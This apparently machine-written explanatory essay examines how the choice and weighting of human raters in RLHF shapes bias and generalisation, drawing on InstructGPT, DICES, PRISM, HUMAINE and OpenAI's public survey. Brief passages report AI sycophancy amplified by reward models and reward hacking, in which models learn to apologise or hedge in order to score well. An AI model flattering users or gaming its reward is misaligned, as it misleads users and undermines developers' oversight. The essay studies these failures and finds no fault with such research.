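# How the choice, selection and weighting of human raters affect bias and generalisation in trained models

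## How human judgements become a model's behaviour

A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Prediction alone does not settle how long or cautious the model's answers should be, or how it should respond when a person has a fact wrong. Developers settle much of this afterwards, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly.

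Raters are the people whose judgements of a model's output are used in training or evaluation (many papers call them "annotators" or "labelers"). All the raters behind a dataset make up its rater pool. The target population is the group whose judgements the developer wants the labels to represent, such as a country, a profession or everyone who uses a product. If the rater pool doesn't match the target population, the trained model can end up with the wrong preferences.

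Judgements come from four main sources. Paid crowd raters, usually working through a data vendor, compare responses to everyday prompts under detailed written instructions. Specialists judge work that a layperson cannot check. *Preference Data*, a 2026 textbook chapter by Lambert, reports that buyers have to book mathematics and coding raters weeks ahead. Members of the public vote between pairs of responses on sites such as Arena. Product users press a thumbs-up or pick one of two responses during their own work, and some companies use those clicks in training.

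Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check the answer, for example by verifying a sum or running code. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training on such checks as a complement to RLHF, because the checks do not measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The pipeline that Liu and colleagues call standard follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It is old, but few later projects have published as much about their raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters after a screening test. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, with some from the raters themselves, and over 96% of the data was in English.

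Raters first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each prompt in a second set of 33,000, a rater ranked between four and nine model-generated responses (the candidate set). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 preference comparisons, each a record that the rater preferred one response to another, so a single ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.

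A reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, was then trained on the comparisons. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Raters never see the responses in that last step. The reward model scores them instead, so any error in how it represents raters' preferences directly affects training. To save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor. The reward model therefore combined different people's views by fitting one set of scores to everybody's choices, usually without a majority vote on individual items.

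Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had trained the model towards the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and made no claim about human values in general.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

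P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A to a given prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the average of this loss over all comparisons as small as possible:

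loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Suppose a fraction p of the comparisons between A and B favour A, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves more generally that if Bradley-Terry holds and the data are ideal, the reward model reproduces the comparison probabilities exactly.

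Nothing in the formula refers to the rater. It assumes that everyone shares one scoring function and that disagreements are chance departures from it. When raters actually want different things, the fit still returns a score, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) spells out what kind of score: one that depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons, with no claim to be a neutral human preference. (There are other rules for combining raters who disagree.)

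Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model's starting point. The change in a response's log-probability replaces its score in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO is simpler to run, but it still assumes a single shared scoring function, so the make-up of the rater pool matters in the same way.

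### Two groups, one score

Suppose two groups of raters judge the same pair of responses, A and B. Group 1 prefers A with probability 0.8, and group 2 with probability 0.1. If group 1 supplies 70% of the comparisons, the fraction favouring A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and A's fitted score minus B's is log(0.59/0.41) = +0.36. If each group supplies half, the fraction is 0.45 and the difference is −0.20, so B now scores higher even though the raters' preferences are the same.

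| Group 1's share of comparisons | Fraction favouring A | Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Model answers A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | +1.39 | over 99% |
| 70% | 0.59 | +0.36 | 86% |
| 57% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.20 | 27% |
| 0% | 0.10 | −2.20 | under 1% |

The switch comes when group 1's share of the comparisons, w, reaches about 57%, where 0.1 + 0.7w = 0.5. If one group works faster and labels more, it therefore has more influence than you would expect from its number of raters.

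The last column uses the known solution to the final training step, as applied in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026): the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the total is 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes that the model starts out giving A and B equally often and that β is 5. At β = 1, the 70% pool would produce a model that answers A 59% of the time, the same split as its raters. At β = 5, the model answers A 86% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but in general stronger optimisation widens any gap that the raters' choices put into the scores.

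Shapira and colleagues tested whether choosing responses by their reward-model scores increases or decreases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses to each question and kept the top-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the rest.

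The pooled score also doesn't show how preferences differ between raters. A figure of 0.59 could come from two opposed groups, or from a uniform crowd in which everyone leans slightly towards A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot distinguish such cases, and that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. In the example, the fitted gap of +0.36 matches neither group's gap, which is +1.39 for group 1 and −2.20 for group 2.

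### Composition bias and random noise

If the target population is split evenly between the two groups, the 70% pool produces composition bias, a systematic error in a model that arises because the rater pool differs from the target population. The bias here is 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.14, which is the excess of group 1 in the pool (0.20) times the difference between the groups (0.70). It would be zero on questions where the groups agree, or if the target population were also 70% group 1.

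Label errors do limited damage if they are random, with no common direction. Raters slip, get tired and contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and found that the median participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs. Some of that may reflect real differences between the prompts, but it is a lot of inconsistency. Replacing a quarter of the labels in the 70% pool with coin flips, however, shrinks the gap from +0.36 to +0.27, which is still positive, and the remaining chance variation averages out as comparisons accumulate.

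A reward model can still learn when most of its training labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response. That was competitive with training on clean labels. The score fell to 0.722 with 75% random labels and to 0.532, close to chance, with fully random labels.

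Collecting more data does not reduce composition bias. With 10,000 comparisons from the 70% pool, the 95% margin of error around 0.59 is about one percentage point, but the true figure for the target population is 14 points away. Large surveys can have the same problem. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overstated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, came much closer.

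A rater's passing moods can cause either noise or bias, depending on whether the resulting errors lean in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects of stress average out if they are independent and centred on a stable judgement, but persist if working conditions push many raters the same way for a long time. This is a hypothesis, and they present no data showing that it happens in preference rating.

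Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, found evidence of composition bias in classifiers trained to detect offensive language in tweets. They simulated two types of rater, one less likely than the other to call a tweet offensive, and a target population split equally between them. When the lenient type supplied two thirds or three quarters of the labels, the classifier's predicted probabilities moved away from the real share of people who found a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types moved further apart. The F1 score, which is calculated only from yes-or-no answers, barely differed between pools. This fits the two-group example, where going from a 70% pool to a 60% one changes the probability considerably but not the winner, so a test that counts only winners would miss the change. For hate speech, which was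 rare in the data, the results were unstable, and the pattern appeared only on tweets that divided raters almost evenly.

A representative pool of raters removes only the bias that comes from over- or under-representing some groups. If most people in the target population like responses that flatter them, a model trained on the judgements of a perfectly representative sample will still learn to flatter.

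### Three kinds of generalisation

Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well a model does on raters, prompts or responses unlike those in its training data. These can fail separately.

Generalisation to new raters is the kind most directly tied to the rater pool. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The drop was small, but all five groups came from the same screened team, so the test gives little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people who would not have passed the screening.

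InstructGPT could follow instructions about code and instructions in languages other than English, even though both were rare in its training data, but it often replied to the latter in English. It did worse on questions with a false premise, which it sometimes accepted as true. Raters can correct a fault only if some prompt brings it out, and the team suspected that too few training prompts had contained false premises.

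Training produces the third kind of novelty. As the language model moves towards higher scores, it starts to write responses that were rare or absent when the raters did their work, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the responses it learned from and on those of the optimised model. These errors are systematic, because training favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot by itself show that a reward model is safe to train against.

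*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that tended to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model learned to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed. The InstructGPT team suspected a milder version of this problem in their own system, which hedged too much on simple questions. They had instructed raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general.

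Dropping the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained with DPO also get worse when training moves them far from their starting point, sometimes within the first pass through the data. The usual remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on responses from the current model. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers these comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. This lets raters see the model's new behaviours while there is still time to mark them down, though whether they do so depends on who is in the pool that week.

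## Deciding whose judgement the labels should represent

A developer can't tell whether a rater pool is biased until it has decided whose judgement the labels should represent. In the two-group example above, the pool's 59% for response A was 14 percentage points too high for an evenly split target population. With the same raters and answers, it would be 28 points too high if group 1 made up only 30% of the target population, and 21 points too low if the developer wanted group 1's judgement alone.

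Researchers often do not decide whose judgement the labels should represent. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews papers that aim to align models with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described "values", although 90% treated values as measurable.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that raters might be doing.

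The first is extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. The designers are then the target population and can overrule any label they think is wrong. The InstructGPT team largely worked this way. It wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases and favoured applicants whose labels agreed with the researchers' own.

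Raters can also supply evidence about something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. Designers need different raters for each. A pharmacist can check the dose, but judging the joke requires a representative sample of the community, or people who are unusually good at predicting its reactions.

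In the authority role, raters' decisions count because of who the raters are. A randomly chosen, representative group acts as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the developer agrees to follow. Unlike a lone rater, the group has the standing to settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | Is outvoting a minority an error? |
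|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' decisions | Someone misread the designers, or the instructions are vague | Only if the minority read the designers correctly |
| Evidence about a fact | People in a position to know | Someone is wrong | Only if the minority is right |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | People hold different views | Yes, because the split is what the developer wants to measure |
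| Authority | A random, representative group | The group has a dispute to settle | Not if the voting rule is fair |

Majority rule is easiest to defend when people vote on many questions and everyone wins some of them. With an ordinary reward model, a group that makes up 20% of the pool could lose on every contested question. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for a failure to take minority preferences into account when there is an ethical reason to consider them, and suspects that developers cause it by treating those preferences as noise.

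Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of the work. A developer that recruits a representative sample and then removes the raters who disagree with its staff no longer has one. If it also tells the public that the raters represented them, it shifts responsibility for the model's behaviour onto people who had little control over it. Some mixtures do make sense. For example, if the designers want the model to follow community standards, they should recruit raters as they would for a survey of the community.

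### Is this reply on abortion balanced?

Suppose a user asks a model whether abortion should be legal, and the model sets out arguments on both sides. Of 100 raters asked whether the reply is balanced, 60 say yes and 40 say no.

If the raters are extending the designers' judgement, the designers need a definition of balance. It might require the reply to give each side's main arguments at similar length and endorse neither. The designers can then check the reply against it themselves. If they find that it fails, the 60 were wrong and the label should be "not balanced". A rater's own position on abortion matters only if it leads them to misapply the definition.

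Whether the reply is "balanced" is too vague a question of fact, so the developer has to split it into narrower ones. Lawyers can check whether the reply states the law correctly, and doctors can check its medical claims. Committed supporters and opponents of abortion rights are best placed to notice when the reply misstates their own arguments. The pool needs people from each of these groups, but not in proportion to their share of the public. If five doctors spot a false medical claim that 95 laypeople miss, a majority vote gives the wrong label.

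If the raters are representative, 60% of the public would call the reply balanced, and the developer should keep that number instead of rounding it up to "balanced". The developer should also compare the two sides, because the overall figure doesn't show whether they disagree. It would still be 60% if half the raters supported abortion rights and 85% of those supporters called the reply balanced, compared with 35% of opponents.

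Raters with authority should get a different question, such as whether the assistant should be allowed to give this reply. A 60–40 vote passes under simple majority rule but fails if the rule requires two thirds, so the developer has to choose the rule before the vote. Coyne assigns political controversies to these raters, including some that have a factual answer, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. But a product used worldwide has no obvious electorate, and panels from different countries could well vote differently.

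### Written rules or raters' own views

Developers also have to choose between giving raters detailed rules and asking for their own view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. Detailed rules suit a social media company that wants a moderation model to apply its content policy. Asking raters for their own view suits a developer that wants to know what a community thinks, and the developer has to name that community first.

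To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
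| A question about whether the tweet met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The third group matters most for RLHF, because an instruction to choose the more "helpful" or "harmless" response is closer to a short definition than to detailed guidelines. Raters given so little guidance seem to fall back on their own opinions, so the labels may reflect the views of whoever the developer hired, even if the developer thinks it is applying a standard.

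High agreement shows that raters applied the rules consistently, but the rules could still be bad. Someone has to choose which view the rules express, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing the rules. One advantage of written rules is that outsiders can read them and object.

Even when the rule stays the same, the wording of the question can change the labels. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four simple codes, including a school meal policy and a pet code for apartment buildings. Some participants saw the rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only said whether the item had certain features, such as high sugar content. The researchers worked out from those answers whether the item broke the rule. The second method labelled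 more items as violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and online comments.

Classifiers trained on the feature labels were worse at predicting people's direct judgements than classifiers trained on those judgements, and they flagged too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20–40% label noise. These classifiers learned from only 2,000 items per code, labelled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the effect on a chat assistant's reward model could be quite different. Still, it would be risky to ask raters whether each side of the abortion debate got equal space and then treat their answers as judgements of balance.

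### OpenAI's public survey

OpenAI has tried using public input to revise its Model Spec, a public document in which its own staff set out rules for how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the US. Each participant ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts on contentious subjects and explained the rankings, without reviewing the Spec itself. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses by applying the Spec.

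On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the Spec, because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preference data, and OpenAI says this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

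Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text, in the Model Spec OpenAI published in October 2025, allows political content for a broad audience and makes clear that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

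OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives OpenAI's reasons for setting aside two other proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI thought the risk of large-scale individual targeting was too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. The October version still barred tailored political persuasion and most erotica.

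In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the participants as a source of evidence, weighing their answers but making the decision itself. A reasonable argument for this is that someone ranking four replies to a single prompt is unlikely to consider what happens when a campaign can order a different message for every voter. But the survey never asked participants to weigh that risk, and OpenAI did not show them its final proposals, so it doesn't know what they would have decided after considering the risk.

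### CoVal and the reasons behind rankings

The survey also collected people's reasons, which OpenAI researchers released as a dataset in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good response, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt, chosen to be compatible.

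The criteria can reveal a conflict that a ranking would hide. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include the Islamic context. CoVal-core has neither. Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Here CoVal-core has criteria for both a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions and a statement that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would say a reply can't do both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in their pool.

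They then tested whether the criteria could predict rankings of new responses. For 140 of the prompts, 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked three responses: the original favourite, a rewrite based on the criteria and a rewrite aimed at general helpfulness. Each response received a score for how well it met the criteria. Both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking with the full set of criteria, and 76% with CoVal-core.

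Part of the gap between 60% and 75% comes from disagreement among raters. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair, a method that always picked the majority's favourite would match the crowd every time but match individuals only 65% of the time. The similar result for new participants is a good sign for generalisation to new raters. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of response, because both rewrites started from the crowd's original favourite. The researchers did not train a model on the criteria, so the results are evidence about predicting ratings, not about how a trained model would behave.

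### Developers, experts or the public

One argument for using the developer's judgement is accountability. If a company's staff set the standard and raters only apply it, it is clear who is responsible when the model causes harm. But a company could adopt a public panel's decisions and still take responsibility for the results. Another argument, from Coyne, is that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. That is a good reason to let them choose the tone, but a weaker reason to let a few employees decide how a widely used product answers moral and political questions.

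The case for relying on expert judgement is strong where there is a fact to know, but harder to defend on moral questions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and whether moral questions have correct answers at all. Experts therefore can't prove that their values are the right ones to build into a model, and they may share biases that disadvantage other people. Defenders of expertise can answer that the public has biases too, and that critics must show a public process would do better.

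Supporters of public authority start from the same uncertainty. They argue that if nobody can show which values are correct, giving everyone affected a say is a fair way to choose. Some also argue that large groups are more accurate, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with doubting that there is one. It could also be used to justify relying on a panel of experts instead of the public.

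That leaves fairness as the better argument. Steingrüber and Baum reply that if a vote is meant to prevent illegitimate coercion, its supporters must first show that a model's built-in values can coerce users. Someone who dislikes one assistant's answers can often switch to another. This reply is less convincing when people have no choice, for example if a government office uses a model to decide their benefit claims.

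Collecting ratings from many people does not alone give those ratings authority. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that RLHF lacks sufficient evidence and political legitimacy when it shapes answers to contested moral questions. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism misunderstands what RLHF is for. They argue that RLHF is a way to build values into a model, and that either experts or the public could choose those values beforehand.

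Steingrüber and Baum favour a hybrid. For instance, the public might identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any it missed. Coyne recommends collecting separate data for each quality, from raters suited to judge it. For the abortion reply, lawyers and doctors could check the facts, a representative panel could decide what balance requires, and trained raters could apply the panel's standard to thousands of other replies. This would cost more than a single rating task, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict.

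## Measuring how far raters' backgrounds shape their judgements

After choosing a target population, a developer has to measure which differences between people affect their ratings, and how much. Counting raters shows which groups are over-represented, but composition bias also depends on how differently those groups judge.

Researchers have looked for differences between demographic groups in how raters judge offensive comments, chatbot safety and everyday chat. They often find that groups differ on average, although some of the reported differences are based on too few people. Even where groups differ, a rater's demographic profile does not predict that person's answers well.

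### Separating the rater from the item

Suppose older raters give comments higher offensiveness scores than younger raters do. Older people may be stricter in general, but these raters could also have been given nastier comments, or a few unusually strict older raters could have raised the group's average.

To rule out the nastier comments, several people from each group have to rate the same items. To rule out a few strict individuals, the study needs many raters in each group, and the analysis has to keep track of who gave each rating. Researchers usually do this with a mixed model:

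rating of item j by rater i = α + β × group(i) + a(i) + c(j) + error

Here α is the baseline and β is the average difference between the groups. The item effect c(j) is how far item j is above or below the average item, and the rater effect a(i) is how strict rater i is compared with others in the same group. The model estimates β directly and treats the item and rater effects as random draws, so they are called random effects.

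An analysis without the rater effect a(i) treats 50 ratings from one strict person as if 50 different people had given them, which can make a group difference look far more certain than it is. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected the POPQUORN dataset, in which 262 people gave 13,036 offensiveness ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments, or about 50 ratings per person. They found significant differences by race and age, using an analysis with item effects but no rater effects. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the analysis with and without rater effects.

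| Raters, compared with a reference group | Difference on the 5-point scale | Standard error without rater effects | Standard error with rater effects | p-value without | p-value with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.18 | 0.04 | 0.16 | below 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.28 | below 0.001 | 0.16 |
| White | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.46 |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | below 0.001 | 0.06 |

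Adding rater effects barely changed the differences between groups, but it made the standard errors 3.6 times as large, and none of the differences remained significant. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings therefore gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias and Model Explanation* (2025) reports a similar change for tweet labels, where gender was not significant in a model with rater and tweet effects.

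These results don't prove that the groups agree. The 95% interval for Hispanic raters in POPQUORN runs from about −0.94 to +0.15, so the true difference could be almost a full point or zero. Recruiting more people would narrow that interval, but collecting more ratings from the same 262 people would hardly change it.

A difference in average strictness matters less for RLHF than for content moderation because it doesn't change preference comparisons. A rater who scores every response half a point more offensive than others do will still rank the responses in the same order. Comparisons change when the gap between groups is larger for some responses than for others, which statisticians call an interaction.

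Maurer and colleagues looked for interactions in four datasets of harmful language. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In D3CODE, an international dataset with over 4,000 raters, women tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments containing slurs about prostitution. When the researchers randomly split the D3CODE raters into two demographically similar groups and analysed each separately, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. It would therefore be premature to build quotas around an interaction found in one pool without checking for it in another.

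### Safety ratings in DICES

Most rating tasks use three to five people per item, too few to compare groups on a single item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far more raters per item. They showed raters conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and asked whether the chatbot's last message was harmful, biased, misleading or otherwise against policy. If a rater answered yes to any of the detailed questions, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

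One part of DICES has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 US raters. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, and removing careless raters left 104. The other part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the US and India.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted mixed models to both parts. They begin with a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. They chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

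Across all conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to report a problem, and East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. These estimates rest on few people, since the whole pool had only 24 East Asian raters. The models also had no term for country, so some of the effect for South Asian women may come from living in India.

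A model with only rater and conversation effects accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The rater effects had already absorbed any average differences between groups, so the increase of 1.6 percentage points doesn't measure all the variation that demographics explain. It means that once you know how strict a rater is, knowing their demographics does little more to help you predict their ratings.

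Professional background also made a difference. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with that of in-house trust and safety experts, and the two disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and the reverse happened on 4%. A model that faithfully learned the experts' labels in DICES would therefore be much stricter than one that learned the crowd's.

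DICES provides good evidence that conversations about racial violence should be rated by enough Black raters. The differences between groups depended on the conversation and on combinations of raters' characteristics, so DICES doesn't support applying a fixed correction to each group's ratings.

### Topics and model rankings in PRISM

Raters in DICES judged conversations that someone else had written, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let people start their own in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. The sample included groups matched to census figures for the UK and the US.

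The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, in 50 words or fewer. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset has 8,011 conversations.

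The first case study tested whether people with different backgrounds raise different topics. A clustering program sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, and the researchers estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the chance of choosing each one. They found 11% of the coefficients significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected if background had nothing to do with topic. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and participants from the US asked about abortion more than those from any other region.

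Background affects what people ask, but most topics drew people from a mix of backgrounds. Among small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

The second case study ranked the 21 models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. PaLM 2 ranked 4 places lower among US participants than overall. Mistral 7B ranked 7 places higher in Africa, and Llama 7B ranked 7 places lower in Asia. These are the largest moves that Kirk and colleagues picked out in each region, and the largest of many noisy changes usually overstates the real one. The noise was considerable, since the top ten models were nearly tied in random samples of 100 people.

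Participants in different places also asked different questions, which can change a model's ranking even if everyone has the same taste. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons about cooking and 40% of those about politics, regardless of the rater. It would win 64% of comparisons in a group that asks 80% of its questions about cooking and the rest about politics, but only 46% in a group with the opposite mix. The model would therefore look better than average to the first group and worse than average to the second.

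Kirk and colleagues point out this problem and partly control for it. Their rankings use 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, each of whom had equal numbers of each conversation type. This prevents one region from having a larger share of conversations about controversial topics than another, but people in Kenya and the US can still bring up different controversies. They also found groups of participants who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Their preferences still differed, which shows that individuals disagree about the same question, but the groups are too small to separate the effect of religion from that of participants' other characteristics.

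The rankings are a good reason to recruit widely if raters will write their own prompts, because a narrow pool would ask a narrower set of questions and might rank a different model first. In a separate simulation, Kirk and colleagues found that letting one group choose the model tended to leave other people worse off. The rankings are weaker evidence that Africans and Americans would disagree about the same pair of answers, which matters when the developer supplies the prompts.

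### Age differences in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is much larger than PRISM but covers only the UK and the US. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that it matters who the participants are.

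Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant chose the better model, or called a tie, on four specific qualities and overall. Counting these five verdicts separately gives 119,890 judgements, or about one full comparison per person. Repeated ratings from the same people made POPQUORN's differences look too certain, but they are therefore much less of a worry here.

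The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and group differences:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

η = θ(A) − θ(B) + (u(A) − u(B)) / √3

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add to 1. A larger ν makes ties more common. Each model has an overall skill θ and an adjustment u, which is the sum of separate terms for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Estimating these terms together helps distinguish, for instance, a preference common among young people from one common among Democrats, many of whom are young. The overall leaderboard then uses census weights, a form of post-stratification.

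Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and first among older people in both countries.

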